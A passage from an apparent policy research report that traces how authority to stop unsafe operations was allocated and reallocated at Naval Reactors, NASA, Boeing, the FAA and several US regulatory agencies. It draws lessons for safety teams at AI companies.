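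| Federal security law, 2002 | A security officer designated by the technology chief | The law fixed the officer's place below the technology chief |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010, and the 2014 rule | Risk committees and chief risk officers | Boards gained access to evidence; the officer's power still varied |

The two older rules created a problem that threatened growth or profits, and finance executives persuaded others that they could solve it. The two newer rules created a post or specified where it sat in the company, but left its holder to acquire influence. Four cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and finance executives were already well placed in 1950. But the contrast suggests that a law might give an AI safety team more power by making its work necessary for a launch than by requiring the company to have a head of safety.

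### How habits last while departments rise and fall

The evidence for lasting habits and the evidence for shifting power conflict partly because the set of companies in some studies changes over time. Fligstein's list of the largest companies changed every decade, and Zorn's sample includes companies founded after 1963. If newcomers replace 3% of the companies on a list each year, 46% of the original companies will be gone after twenty years, so a new arrangement could spread to nearly half the list without any company changing its own.

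Replacement on that scale could not fully explain the rise of the chief financial officer. The share of companies with one grew from 8% to 80% in about 22 years. For that to happen, each year roughly 7% of the companies without one must have either created the post or given way to a company that had it. Many existing companies probably did create it. If first allocations changed at that rate, fewer than a quarter would last two decades, but creating a finance post is much easier than taking away a chief executive's stop right.

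The bank study, by contrast, followed the same companies and compared them with one another. They could all have become more careful after 1998 while the least careful ones still ranked lowest.

The two kinds of evidence also describe different things, one who leads a company and the other how much risk it takes. More than half of the banks changed their chief executive between 1998 and 2006 without any clear break in the pattern. Their dependence on short-term funding and rapid growth did not come from one person's decisions, so a new chief executive would not necessarily have changed it.

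Moving safety authority in an AI company could therefore be easier than making the company safer. Whoever gained the right to stop releases would have to overcome the existing launch dates, revenue targets and commitments to investors each time they used it, and might approve much the same releases as before.

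## Case histories of safety authority in submarines, spaceflight and aircraft

Company records seldom show who could have stopped a particular decision. Investigators ask that question after a disaster, so official reports on submarines, spacecraft and aircraft are some of the best evidence on safety authority. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion office, Naval Reactors, has kept its original allocation of safety authority for more than 75 years. NASA promised its safety staff more authority after losing the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, but they still lacked it when *Columbia* broke up in 2003. Boeing gained power over the engineers who checked its aircraft on the government's behalf, then lost some of it after two crashes.

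### One admiral in two organizations

In 1946 the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about nuclear reactors. By 1949 he headed both the nuclear power branch of the Navy's Bureau of Ships and the naval reactors branch of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled US nuclear work. He could send the commission a request as a naval officer and approve it as a commission official. Anyone in one organization who wanted to overrule him had to take the other into account.

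Rickover also had supporters in Congress. The Navy had twice passed him over for promotion, which would have forced him to retire, but in 1953 senators pressed it to reconsider and he became a rear admiral. He kept both posts until January 1982, when the Reagan administration retired him at the age of 82.

An executive order took effect the next day. Its text, which the Reagan Library (1982) publishes in full, gives one of its purposes as "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the program. It contains several protections:

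- One person heads both the Navy's unit and the unit in the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's reactor work.
- The President must approve the appointment, and the director must have experience in naval nuclear propulsion.
- The term is eight years. The secretaries of the Navy and of Energy can end it early, but only if they agree.
- The director sets and enforces reactor safety standards, and must agree to the choice of people who supervise, operate or maintain the reactors.
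- The director has direct access to both secretaries.

The director enforces the standards and can reject a reactor's operators. Those powers give the director most of the authority needed to keep a ship in port, although the order does not mention a right to stop one. The director also has far more job security than OpenAI's safety advisers, who serve one-year terms.

A later president could have revoked the order without Congress. Congress ended that in October 1984 by providing that the order would stay in force "until changed by law" (U.S. Code, 2012). In 1999, Congress created a new agency within the Department of Energy to manage nuclear weapons and placed Naval Reactors inside it. But the U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security* excludes the office's functions from the agency head's authority. In December 2025, Congress moved the 1984 provision to another part of the code and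 kept its wording, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025).

### Lock-in, success or legal protection

Naval Reactors does not meet the test for lock-in. The Navy still runs reactors in crewed submarines, so the original reason for a powerful technical director remains. There is also no widely accepted better arrangement, and no record of repeated failed attempts to introduce one.

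Success is a more plausible explanation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) credited the nuclear Navy with more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the rate had been one accident every 1,800 reactor-years, a record this clean would have had about a 5% chance. The record makes a high accident rate unlikely, but good engineering might have produced the same record under a different division of authority.

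Success doesn't fully explain why the office lasted, because organizations often reorganize successful offices, especially after a dominant founder leaves. The arrangement was most at risk when Rickover left, and the order was in place the next day. Its drafters evidently did not trust habit to preserve the program. Seven directors have followed Rickover, and not all of them served eight years. The office also survived the abolition of the Atomic Energy Commission, when Congress separated promoting nuclear power from regulating it. Most likely, success won the office its legal protection, which then made it hard for any one secretary or president to change the office.

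The history of Naval Reactors is weak evidence for imprinting. Its founder was there to defend his arrangement for the first 33 years, and the law protected it for most of the next 44. The case shows that a first allocation of authority can last for generations, but not that it would last without such help.

Naval Reactors also breaks a common rule of safety design, because its director is responsible for both building reactors and keeping them safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board nevertheless admired it. The Board thought the important separation was between program managers, who worry about cost and schedule, and the engineers responsible for technical requirements. Naval Reactors sets the operating limits for the fleet's reactors. This arrangement depends heavily on the quality of one director, and an independent safety office might notice mistakes that the director and the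 office's engineers share.

### A submarine program that began with an accident

SUBSAFE, the Navy's other well-known safety program, did start with a disaster. In April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard, probably after flooding. Two months later the Navy began the program to certify that submarines could keep water out and recover from flooding.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Navy restricted each submarine's depth and maneuvers by default until an independent check recertified it. A commander who wanted a fully usable submarine therefore needed the certifiers to act. Program managers could not relax a requirement without approval from both the technical authority and a separate organization that verified compliance. The Navy's submarine safety program was also fairly well protected from budget pressure, and it was still working forty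 years after it began.

SUBSAFE could stop a ship without anyone having to win an argument. The Navy was unusually well placed to give it this power because it was the only customer for its submarines and no competitor could launch first.

### The silent safety program

NASA's early safety offices were weaker. In the early 1960s the agency had a reliability office at headquarters, but the human spaceflight program paid for it, and by 1963 it had disappeared from the organization chart. Contractors and project offices then oversaw their own risks. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and made NASA set up separate safety offices, which still got money from the programs they were supposed to check.

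*Challenger* broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, was surprised that witnesses never mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch, when engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued against launching in the cold.

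NASA's chief engineer was in overall charge of safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At two of the three main shuttle centers, safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were meant to check. Staff numbers had also fallen, because NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" and expected routine flights to need less checking.

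After severe O-ring damage on a flight in 1985, the booster project placed formal launch constraints on the next six flights, meaning that the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. The project then waived its own constraints, and the managers above it never learned that they existed. Because the same people could both impose and waive the constraints, the constraints did not stop any launches.

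### What changed between *Challenger* and *Columbia*

NASA quickly followed the commission's recommendation, creating a headquarters safety office under an associate administrator in July 1986. But after another seven astronauts died aboard *Columbia* in February 2003, investigators found many of the same weaknesses. A piece of insulating foam had hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and managers had refused a request from engineers for pictures of the damage.

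| | What the commission found in 1986 | What it recommended | What the board found in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Safety offices at two centers reported to managers they were checking | An office independent of every program | One official had four roles across a center, the shuttle program and headquarters |
| Funding | Cuts in safety staff | Enough staff for proper oversight | Programs bought safety services, so they paid their own overseers |
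| Standing | No safety representative at the crucial teleconference | An associate administrator with direct authority throughout NASA | An associate administrator who set policy and gave advice; safety staff mostly silent about the foam |

The most important part of the 1986 reform was never carried out, rather than being adopted and later reversed. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the new associate administrator did not receive direct authority over safety work at the centers. The commission had asked for enough staff without specifying who should pay for them. In 1990 Congress's auditors recommended central funding to make the safety offices independent, but NASA did not introduce it. The reform therefore widened access to evidence and advice but largely did not change who could stop a launch.

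Shuttle safety oversight weakened in some ways from 1996, when NASA gave most shuttle operations to a single contractor and replaced much of its direct inspection with reviews and statistics. NASA also cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. By 2003 there were 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed for ten years.

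The headquarters safety office had formal authority, since it signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. NASA also told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. Safety officials could make little use of either power because they lacked the staff to do their own analysis. In meetings, they had to approve the program's engineering or argue against people who knew more than they did. The engineers who wanted pictures of *Columbia*'s wing had a similar problem, because managers expected them to show that there was a danger before they got the evidence they needed to show it.

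In 2002, months before the accident, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch. NASA and its contractor would hold the other two, and no shuttle could fly without all three. By 2003 NASA came close to meeting the test for lock-in, because a better arrangement was known and earlier attempts to strengthen safety staff had achieved little. It may not have met the first condition, because the pressures of money and schedule that had produced the old arrangement were still there.

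### Technical authority after 2003

The board recommended a technical engineering authority that alone could waive technical standards. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct authority over all shuttle safety staff.

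NASA's first version gave the authority to the chief engineer, who delegated it to selected engineers by written warrant. NASA also founded an Engineering and Safety Center to run its own tests and analyses. Under NASA's plan, the center was to be funded mainly by the safety office and its counterparts at the field centers. This addressed one of the weaknesses of 1986, since safety staff could now get technical evidence from outside the program.

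Michael Griffin became head of NASA in 2005 and revised the system in 2006. He wanted technical authority to run through the directors of NASA's field centers, separately from program managers. The minutes in SpaceRef's *NASA Strategic Management Council Meeting* (2007) record him calling this separation of powers the foundation of technical authority. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* list separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, and describe the revised system as carrying out the board's recommendation.

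NASA's program management rules require the relevant technical authority's formal agreement before a program accepts a safety risk, so the authority does more than advise. But if a manager and a technical authority disagree, they take the dispute to the next level up, and the manager may proceed "at risk" in the meantime. NASA's administrator, who is also responsible for budgets and launch dates, makes the final decision. The authority can therefore make it awkward for a program to go ahead, but it is not the body the board had wanted, which nobody in the program could bypass.

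The system has nevertheless lasted much better than the 1986 reform. One reason may be continued oversight. After *Columbia*, Congress required the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to report every year on whether NASA was following the board's recommendations. In 2018 a NASA council reviewed the arrangement and decided to keep both the structure and its independent funding, according to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). The council also asked the finance chief to look for gaps in that funding.

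One program had already returned to an earlier practice by 2017, when GAO, Congress's auditing office, reviewed NASA's deep-space exploration program. It found officials who held engineering and safety jobs while also acting as the technical authorities overseeing those areas, so they would have had to object to their own decisions. GAO recommended ending the dual roles. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Warns NASA to Avoid Management Mistakes*, NASA defended the arrangement as successful but planned to separate the roles as the program moved toward testing.

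### NASA in 2026

In 2024, thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed during a test flight as the capsule approached the International Space Station with two astronauts aboard. Boeing believed the capsule could bring them home safely, but NASA disagreed and returned it empty. The decision was costly and embarrassing, and NASA might not have made it at the time of the *Columbia* accident.

NASA's own investigation was much more critical. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes administrator Jared Isaacman as saying that advocacy for the program "exceeded reasonable bounds". NASA had supervised Boeing so lightly that it lacked the knowledge to certify the capsule with confidence. It had also failed to classify the flight as a serious mishap at the time. Safety authority worked once the astronauts were in obvious danger,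 but not earlier, when it could have prevented the flight.

A lack of staff could weaken the system further. In its February 2026 annual report, the safety panel listed technical authority, workforce and budgets among NASA's main challenges. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel expected cuts to leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. A technical authority with too few engineers could end up signing papers it cannot check, like the safety office of 2003.

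NASA changed the reporting lines again in May 2026, when it announced that the associate administrator, its most senior official below the political appointees, would also be chief engineer (NASA, 2026). In the governance model that NASA (2013) described, the associate administrator was a leading figure on the program side, so combining the jobs would have put one person on both sides of the separation between programs and engineering. But the directorates that run missions now report to the administrator instead, so the associate administrator is no longer in that chain of command. NASA argues that the change protects the autonomy of engineering decisions, and it might, since the chief engineer now has a much higher rank. The risk is that someone so close to the administrator will share the administrator's deadlines. The safety office still has its own chief, and the first serious disagreement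 over a Moon mission should show how much independence remains.

### How Boeing came to supervise its own inspectors

A US manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. The FAA has never had enough specialists to check everything, so it has long authorized some of the manufacturers' engineers to determine on its behalf whether designs meet its standards. For many years it appointed these engineers individually, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. In 2009 it gave Boeing a broader authorization, under which Boeing selected the engineers and they reported to Boeing managers.

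This was a reallocation, because the power to appoint the person who could object moved from the FAA to the company. No accident prompted the change. The FAA still formally certified aircraft, but it had less control in practice.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans (32%) to Boeing, and that by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). In an internal 2016 survey, which a House committee later published, 39% of the authorized engineers who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

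Other Boeing engineers reported mainly to the managers of particular aircraft programs, who were responsible for cost and delivery dates. The chief engineer had less influence over their careers.

The MAX had a new automatic system that could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The system contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA was among the last major regulators to act.

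### The repairs at Boeing

Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. The next month the company announced that its engineers would report through the chief engineer, who would report to the chief executive. It also set up a product safety organization whose head would answer to both the chief engineer and the board committee.

The new reporting line moved control over engineers' careers away from the program managers. But Boeing did not announce that the safety organization could halt production or delivery, and the chief engineer still depended on a chief executive who had to meet financial targets.

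In 2020, Congress went further and required the FAA to approve each engineer a manufacturer selected to act on the agency's behalf. It also prohibited manufacturers from interfering with these engineers' work. The law gave the FAA back part of the power it had lost in 2009. It also ordered the agency to convene an expert panel, which reported on Boeing in February 2024.

The panel found that reorganizing the unit of authorized engineers and changing their formal bosses had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But managers who wanted a quick approval could still punish an engineer through pay or by ranking them higher on the furlough list. The panel also found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture, and confusion about Boeing's safety procedures.

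A few weeks before the report came out, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Nobody died. This was a manufacturing failure, and the 2019 reforms had focused on design engineers and done less for mechanics and quality inspectors in the factory.

The FAA grounded similar aircraft and limited MAX production to 38 a month. In 2019 it had also taken over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of those certificates again, with the FAA and Boeing alternating weeks, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 a month. These controls differed from Boeing's internal reforms because the FAA could loosen or tighten them without asking the company's management.

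### The record sheets compared

The table applies the record sheet to the main changes. It omits SUBSAFE because the *Columbia* investigators gave few details of who held authority before 1963.

| Entry | Naval Reactors, 1982–1984 | NASA, 1986 | NASA, 2003–2006 | Boeing, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First allocation | One director in two organizations, from 1949 | Contractors and project offices, by 1963 | The same | FAA appointed the engineers acting for it; program managers directed most others |
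| Prompt | Founder's retirement | *Challenger* | *Columbia* | Two 737 MAX crashes |
| Who forced it | The President, then Congress | A presidential commission | An investigation board, with yearly checks ordered by Congress | Regulators and Congress; the board acted under pressure |
| Powers that moved | None; the law protected existing ones | Seeing evidence and recommending | Part of the power to stop, through formal agreement to risks | Part of the power to appoint and dismiss |
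| Duration | 44 years so far | Ineffective by 1990 | About 20 years, with some dual roles | Only partly effective in 2024 |

Accidents clearly make change possible for a time. The Navy started SUBSAFE within two months of an accident, while NASA in 1986 and Boeing in 2019 announced new structures within about six months. But speed did not predict how long a change would last. NASA took three years after *Columbia* to settle on its present system, which has lasted longer than its quick 1986 reform. This may be partly because it takes time to rearrange budgets and careers so that safety staff can object without being penalized.

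A separate budget seems to have made a difference at NASA. The earlier reform without one failed, while the later system, which has independent funding, has survived for two decades. NASA changed several other things at the same time, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the budget. Still, money matters because an office that cannot pay for its own analysis has to rely on what the program tells it.

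Control of appointments is the strongest protection at Naval Reactors, where two secretaries must agree to dismiss the director early. It is the weakest point at Boeing, where a manager could harm an engineer's career without dismissing them. So anyone asking who can fire an objector should probably also ask who sets the objector's pay and decides their next job.

The right to stop an operation did little on its own. NASA's booster project had that right in 1985 and waived it, and the headquarters safety office signed the launch certificates before the *Columbia* accident. The right seems to work better when the operation stops by default, as it does under SUBSAFE, and when the people who want to proceed cannot grant their own exceptions.

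Every change that has held well has had outside enforcement. Naval Reactors is protected by a law that only Congress can repeal, and Boeing answers to a regulator that can refuse a certificate. NASA has only a panel that reports and recommends, and its technical authority has eroded more than the Navy's. If an AI company could choose only one of the four supports, these histories suggest outside enforcement, because the company's own leaders could easily withdraw the other three. This assumes that the enforcer stays independent and competent, but enforcers can give authority away, as the FAA did before 2019.

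### The accidents that changed nothing

Famous cases are a poor sample. Historians study Naval Reactors because it lasted, and the *Columbia* investigators chose it as a model because it had avoided accidents. Suppose each of thirty offices had a 3.4% chance per year of losing its authority. About half would keep it for two decades. About two would still have it after 77 years by luck alone, and those two would attract the most attention.

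Investigators also examine safety arrangements most closely after a disaster. Many organizations may have had safety offices as weak as NASA's without suffering an accident that exposed them. If so, weak safety authority is less closely linked to disaster than these histories suggest.

The most serious gap in these case histories is the accidents and near misses after which safety authority stayed where it was. For example, after several close calls with the shuttle, a team NASA appointed in 1999 concluded that the agency's safety organization was not independent enough. NASA then formed another team, which recommended better communication and a culture of trust, but the safety offices continued to depend on the programs for money. This episode is well known only because *Columbia* was lost three years later. Without a count of similar episodes, nobody can say how often accidents change who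 holds safety authority, and the rate could be far lower than the famous cases would suggest.

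## How long government agencies and their powers last

Nobody has counted how often safety offices keep their authority after an accident, but political scientists have measured how long whole government agencies last, with very different results. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that about 85% of the US agencies he traced from 1923 still existed fifty years later. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis found that 59% of the agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997.

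Neither count measures authority directly. An agency can keep its name while losing a power, or disappear and hand its powers to a successor.

### Why the two counts disagree

Kaufman listed the agencies inside the executive departments in 1923 and again in 1973. By 1973, 27 of the about 175 agencies on the earlier list no longer existed. That is a loss of roughly 0.3% a year, and at that rate about 94% of agencies would last two decades.

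Lewis used the government's official manual to find 426 agencies founded from 1946 onward, of which 251 had ended. The article gives the proportion as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%. The data cover 6,550 agency-years, so about 3.8% of agencies ended each year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate. If that rate were constant, 46% of agencies would last two decades.

Much of the difference comes from sampling. An agency founded in 1933 and abolished in 1943 appears on neither of Kaufman's lists. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments and admitted that his selection favored continuity.

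The missing agencies include many of the short-lived ones. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed 63 organizations that the US government set up under Franklin Roosevelt between 1933 and 1936. More than half lasted no longer than twelve years, but 20 survived for at least fifty, and 16 still existed in 2007. These figures imply that an organization's yearly risk of ending was about 6% in its first twelve years and only 1% over the next 38.

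*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found a similar pattern among agencies founded after 1945, whose risk of ending peaked about five years after they began. Many of Kaufman's agencies had probably passed the age of highest risk before 1923. The risk may fall partly because short-lived organizations drop out early, such as the New Deal's relief organizations for the unemployed, which lasted about eight years on average.

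Estimates of how long agencies last also depend on what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it outright, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Kaufman was more willing to trace an agency through such changes. Lewis's definition also groups endings that supporters of an agency's work opposed with endings they welcomed. For example, the government closed four narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration, and supporters of tougher enforcement preferred the new agency.

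Lewis's sample is the better guide to whether first allocations last, because it follows each agency from its founding. Agencies in the sample ended at a rate slightly above 3.4% a year, the rate at which half of all first allocations would last twenty years. But agencies' powers could end at a higher or lower rate than the agencies themselves.

### Hostile successors and friendly ones

Lewis found that agencies are most likely to be terminated when their opponents take power. An agency's yearly risk of termination was about two thirds higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was founded. The risk also roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, since an agency then had fewer defenders.

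Even when everyone agrees that an agency has failed, politics affects the remedy. In 1950 and 1951, congressional investigators found that outsiders had influenced lending at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender. Both parties accepted this finding, but Democrats wanted to put the agency under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to end when the government had a large deficit, so financial pressure seems to matter less than one might expect.

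The New Deal organizations are an exception to the explanation that hostile successors abolish agencies. Democrats founded them, and Boin and colleagues found that a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83% of those that ended. Some had finished their work, and others had presumably disappointed their own supporters. A safety office in a company could likewise lose its authority under the same leaders who created it.

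### Why politicians try to bind their successors

Politicians who create an agency know that someone else will eventually run it. In a 1989 chapter quoted in *Moe*, a set of study notes on Wikisum, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that the winning side therefore accepts rigid rules it would never choose on technical grounds. Detailed laws and limits on political appointments make an agency clumsier but harder for opponents to redirect. Opponents usually have a say in the design too, and they may want an agency that works badly. Moe thought these first choices about structure were "normally far more enduring" than later ones.

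In a market, people who expect to lose from an arrangement can walk away. But citizens who lose a vote must live with the agency the winners design, as Moe points out in *Power and Political Institutions*. A first allocation of authority may therefore last because it suited whoever had power at the time, even if it was never a good solution.

*The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1999), by McNollgast (a joint pen name for Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast), puts more emphasis on political compromise. A law is often a deal between people who would each like to change it later. They worry about agency drift, in which officials pursue their own aims, and political drift, in which a president or committee pulls the agency away from the original deal. Required procedures limit both, because it is harder for an agency to change policy suddenly if it must publish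 its evidence, hear objections and defend its decision in court.

The Administrative Procedure Act, named in the article's title, is an example. In 1940, Roosevelt vetoed a bill that would have imposed strict procedures on his new agencies, but six years later New Deal Democrats supported the act. McNollgast argues that their interests had changed because Roosevelt had died, they expected to lose the presidency, and the courts were now full of judges sympathetic to the New Deal. Strict procedures could now hamper a Republican administration instead of their own.

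People who expect to stay in power have less reason to protect their programs from successors. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2000) argues that when election results are fairly predictable, only the group unlikely to win office protects its programs. By analogy, a founder who expects to run an AI company for another twenty years has little reason to put safety authority outside the chief executive's control, and has more reason if they expect to lose control after a stock market listing.

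A new majority that dislikes a protected agency can repeal the protection, so these theories need to explain why protection lasts. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, argues that agencies a president cannot easily direct tend to stay close to the views of the middle of Congress, which change more slowly than those of successive presidents. Congress therefore has less reason to abolish them. Lewis had no direct measure of agencies' policies, so the claim that they stay close to the middle of Congress remains an assumption.

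### Whether the protections lengthen an agency's life

The same article estimates how several protections affect an agency's chance of surviving fifty years.

| Feature of the agency | Estimated chance of surviving fifty years |
|---|---|
| Congress created it by statute | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than if the executive had created it |
| It bypasses the president's normal budget review | About 60%, compared with 20% |
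| The law limits how many of its leaders may belong to one party | More than twice as high |
| Its leaders serve fixed terms | About 35%, compared with 25%, a difference that could be due to chance |
| A board or commission runs it | About one third as high as under a single head, other features being equal |

The last row is surprising because people often recommend boards as a protection. Lewis found that commissions lasted well only when they also had fixed terms and limits on how many members could come from one party. In the New Deal group, having a board raised an agency's risk of ending for about the first six and a half years and lowered it afterward. Formal independence from other agencies also raised the risk at first, then lowered it after about five and a half years. Boin and colleagues also found no clear effect from expiry clauses.

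The table may overstate how much an agency's design affects its survival. An agency with strong supporters is more likely to be created by statute, and those supporters could keep it alive whatever its structure. Lewis controlled for the political conditions at founding and the type of work, but could not measure support directly. Still, the difference for statutes is so large that support is unlikely to explain all of it. In a company, the nearest equivalent to a statute is probably a charter rule that the chief executive cannot change alone.

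Courts can remove a protection that Congress has left in place. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could require presidents to have a good reason for dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that legal experts had long expected the result because the justices had been weakening the precedent for years. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently.

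The president gained the power to dismiss the people who run the commission, which makes this a reallocation. A count of agencies would show no change, because the commission still exists. The protection from dismissal dated from the commission's founding law of 1914, and the precedent that upheld it had lasted 91 years.

An agency's powers can also outlast the agency. Lewis notes that when the government closes an agency, it nearly always gives the work to another one. After Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Transportation Department took over its remaining duties. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) likewise distinguish between ending an agency and ending its policy. The next three cases therefore track authority over safety, whichever agency holds it.

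### Nuclear power and the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and at first kept almost all nuclear technology in government hands. In 1954, Congress let private companies build reactors and gave the commission two conflicting jobs, encouraging the new industry and licensing its plants.

The problem was visible within two years. In 1956 the commission's safety advisers doubted there was enough evidence that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission approved construction anyway and initially kept the advisers' report from the public. In 1957 Congress required it to publish such reports. The staff of the congressional atomic energy committee also examined whether to separate regulation from promotion, but Congress kept both in the commission.

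In 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission gave its regulatory staff their own director, who reported directly to the five commissioners. This partly separated the regulators from the staff who promoted nuclear power. However, the commissioners still headed both sides, so they kept the power to refuse a license.

Congress eventually split the Atomic Energy Commission without a reactor disaster forcing it to. In the early 1970s, long public hearings on emergency cooling systems exposed disagreement among the government's own experts and damaged trust in the commission. The 1973 oil embargo then made energy research urgent, and President Nixon and Congress wanted to gather that research into one agency, where a licensing office would have been out of place. Congress passed the law in October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975.

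This was a real reallocation, and it came seventeen years after Congress's staff had studied the idea. Much else stayed the same, though. The regulatory staff and their rules moved to the new commission, whose first chairman had been a member of the old one.

The reform also covered only the commercial industry. The research agency, and later the Department of Energy, continued to oversee safety at most of the government's own nuclear sites, including weapons plants. Naval Reactors also stayed outside the new regulator's authority. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to review safety at the defense sites, but the board makes recommendations and cannot order a shutdown. The arrangement that Congress ended for commercial power after twenty years has therefore lasted almost eighty in weapons work.

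The new regulator's independence from the president has been less secure. President Trump dismissed one commissioner in June 2025, and the reasoning of the 2026 Supreme Court decision probably applies to the other commissioners.

### Offshore drilling and the Minerals Management Service

In January 1982 the interior secretary, James Watt, created the Minerals Management Service by order, without a new law. The agency was soon leasing the seabed to oil companies, collecting the government's share of the proceeds, and checking that drilling was safe. It collected billions of dollars a year, and stopping a well could reduce the income it was responsible for collecting.

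It is unclear when officials knew about this conflict, though anyone could have seen it in 1982 because all three jobs were public knowledge. The best-known warning came in 2008, when the department's inspector general reported that staff in a royalty office had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with their employees. But that report was mainly about misconduct. The department responded with ethics rules and closed a royalty program, but left safety and revenue in the same agency.

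On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into three parts. Revenue collection moved to a separate office in October 2010. A year later, one new bureau took over leasing and another took over permits and inspections.

The case resembles Boeing's more than the nuclear regulator's. The people who approve drilling no longer work for the people who sell leases, which is a considerable improvement. But both bureaus stayed in the Interior Department under the same assistant secretary, and many employees moved with their jobs. The bureaus were still separate at the end of 2024, but no founding statute protected them. A secretary had created and later divided the original agency by order, so a later secretary could try to recombine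 the bureaus by order.

### Drug safety after Vioxx

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug and then watches for side effects that the trials missed. Before 2004, the office that approved new drugs also decided what to do about problems with drugs already on sale, so reviewers might have to admit that their own approval had been a mistake. A smaller safety office studied reports of harm and gave advice.

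Three medical researchers proposed an independent drug safety board in 1998, after several harmful medicines were withdrawn. The FDA's funding also favored the staff who approved drugs. Since 1992, drug companies had paid fees that financed faster reviews, and for the first ten years the FDA could not spend them on monitoring approved drugs.

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Two months later David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's safety office, told a Senate committee that the agency could not protect the public from another Vioxx. In 2006 Congress's auditors found that the safety office had no independent power to make decisions. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, recommended that the safety office and the office that approves new drugs share authority over drugs after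 approval.

In September 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order companies to study an approved drug further or change its label. Previously, the agency had mostly had to negotiate, and agreeing on a stronger label for Vioxx had taken more than a year. Timing helped, because Congress had to renew an expiring law on company fees, and the safety provisions passed in the same bill.

The law moved power from companies to the agency but shifted much less power between offices within it. In 2005, senators had proposed a separate center for approved drugs, but the proposal failed. The FDA later promised the safety office an equal voice in important safety decisions, but in 2009 the auditors found that the agency still had no timetable for giving that office further authority held by the office that approves drugs.

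This case comes closer to lock-in than the other two because reformers had an alternative and failed to get it. Whether the alternative was better is debatable. The staff who approved a drug know it best, and a separate safety office might give too little weight to patients who benefit from it. That was one reason to prefer joint authority to a separate center.

### How the intervals compare with "decades"

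The time before a change depends on the starting date. The table gives the time from the first allocation, and from a prominent public warning, to the law or order that brought the change.

| Case | Time from first allocation to change | Time from warning to change | Who could stop the activity afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial nuclear power | 20 years, 1954–1974 | 17 years, from the 1957 study | A separate commission |
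| Offshore drilling | 28 years, 1982–2010 | 2 years, from the 2008 scandal | A separate bureau in the same department |
| Approved drugs | No clear starting date | 9 years, from the 1998 proposal to the 2007 law | The FDA, with stronger powers, but still largely through the approving office |

Both arrangements with a clear starting date lasted at least two decades, so first allocations of safety authority can last that long. The evidence that they resist correction for decades is weaker, because only the nuclear case has a long gap between a serious proposal for separation and the change. Offshore drilling went much longer without reform, but for most of that time few people seem to have tried to change it.

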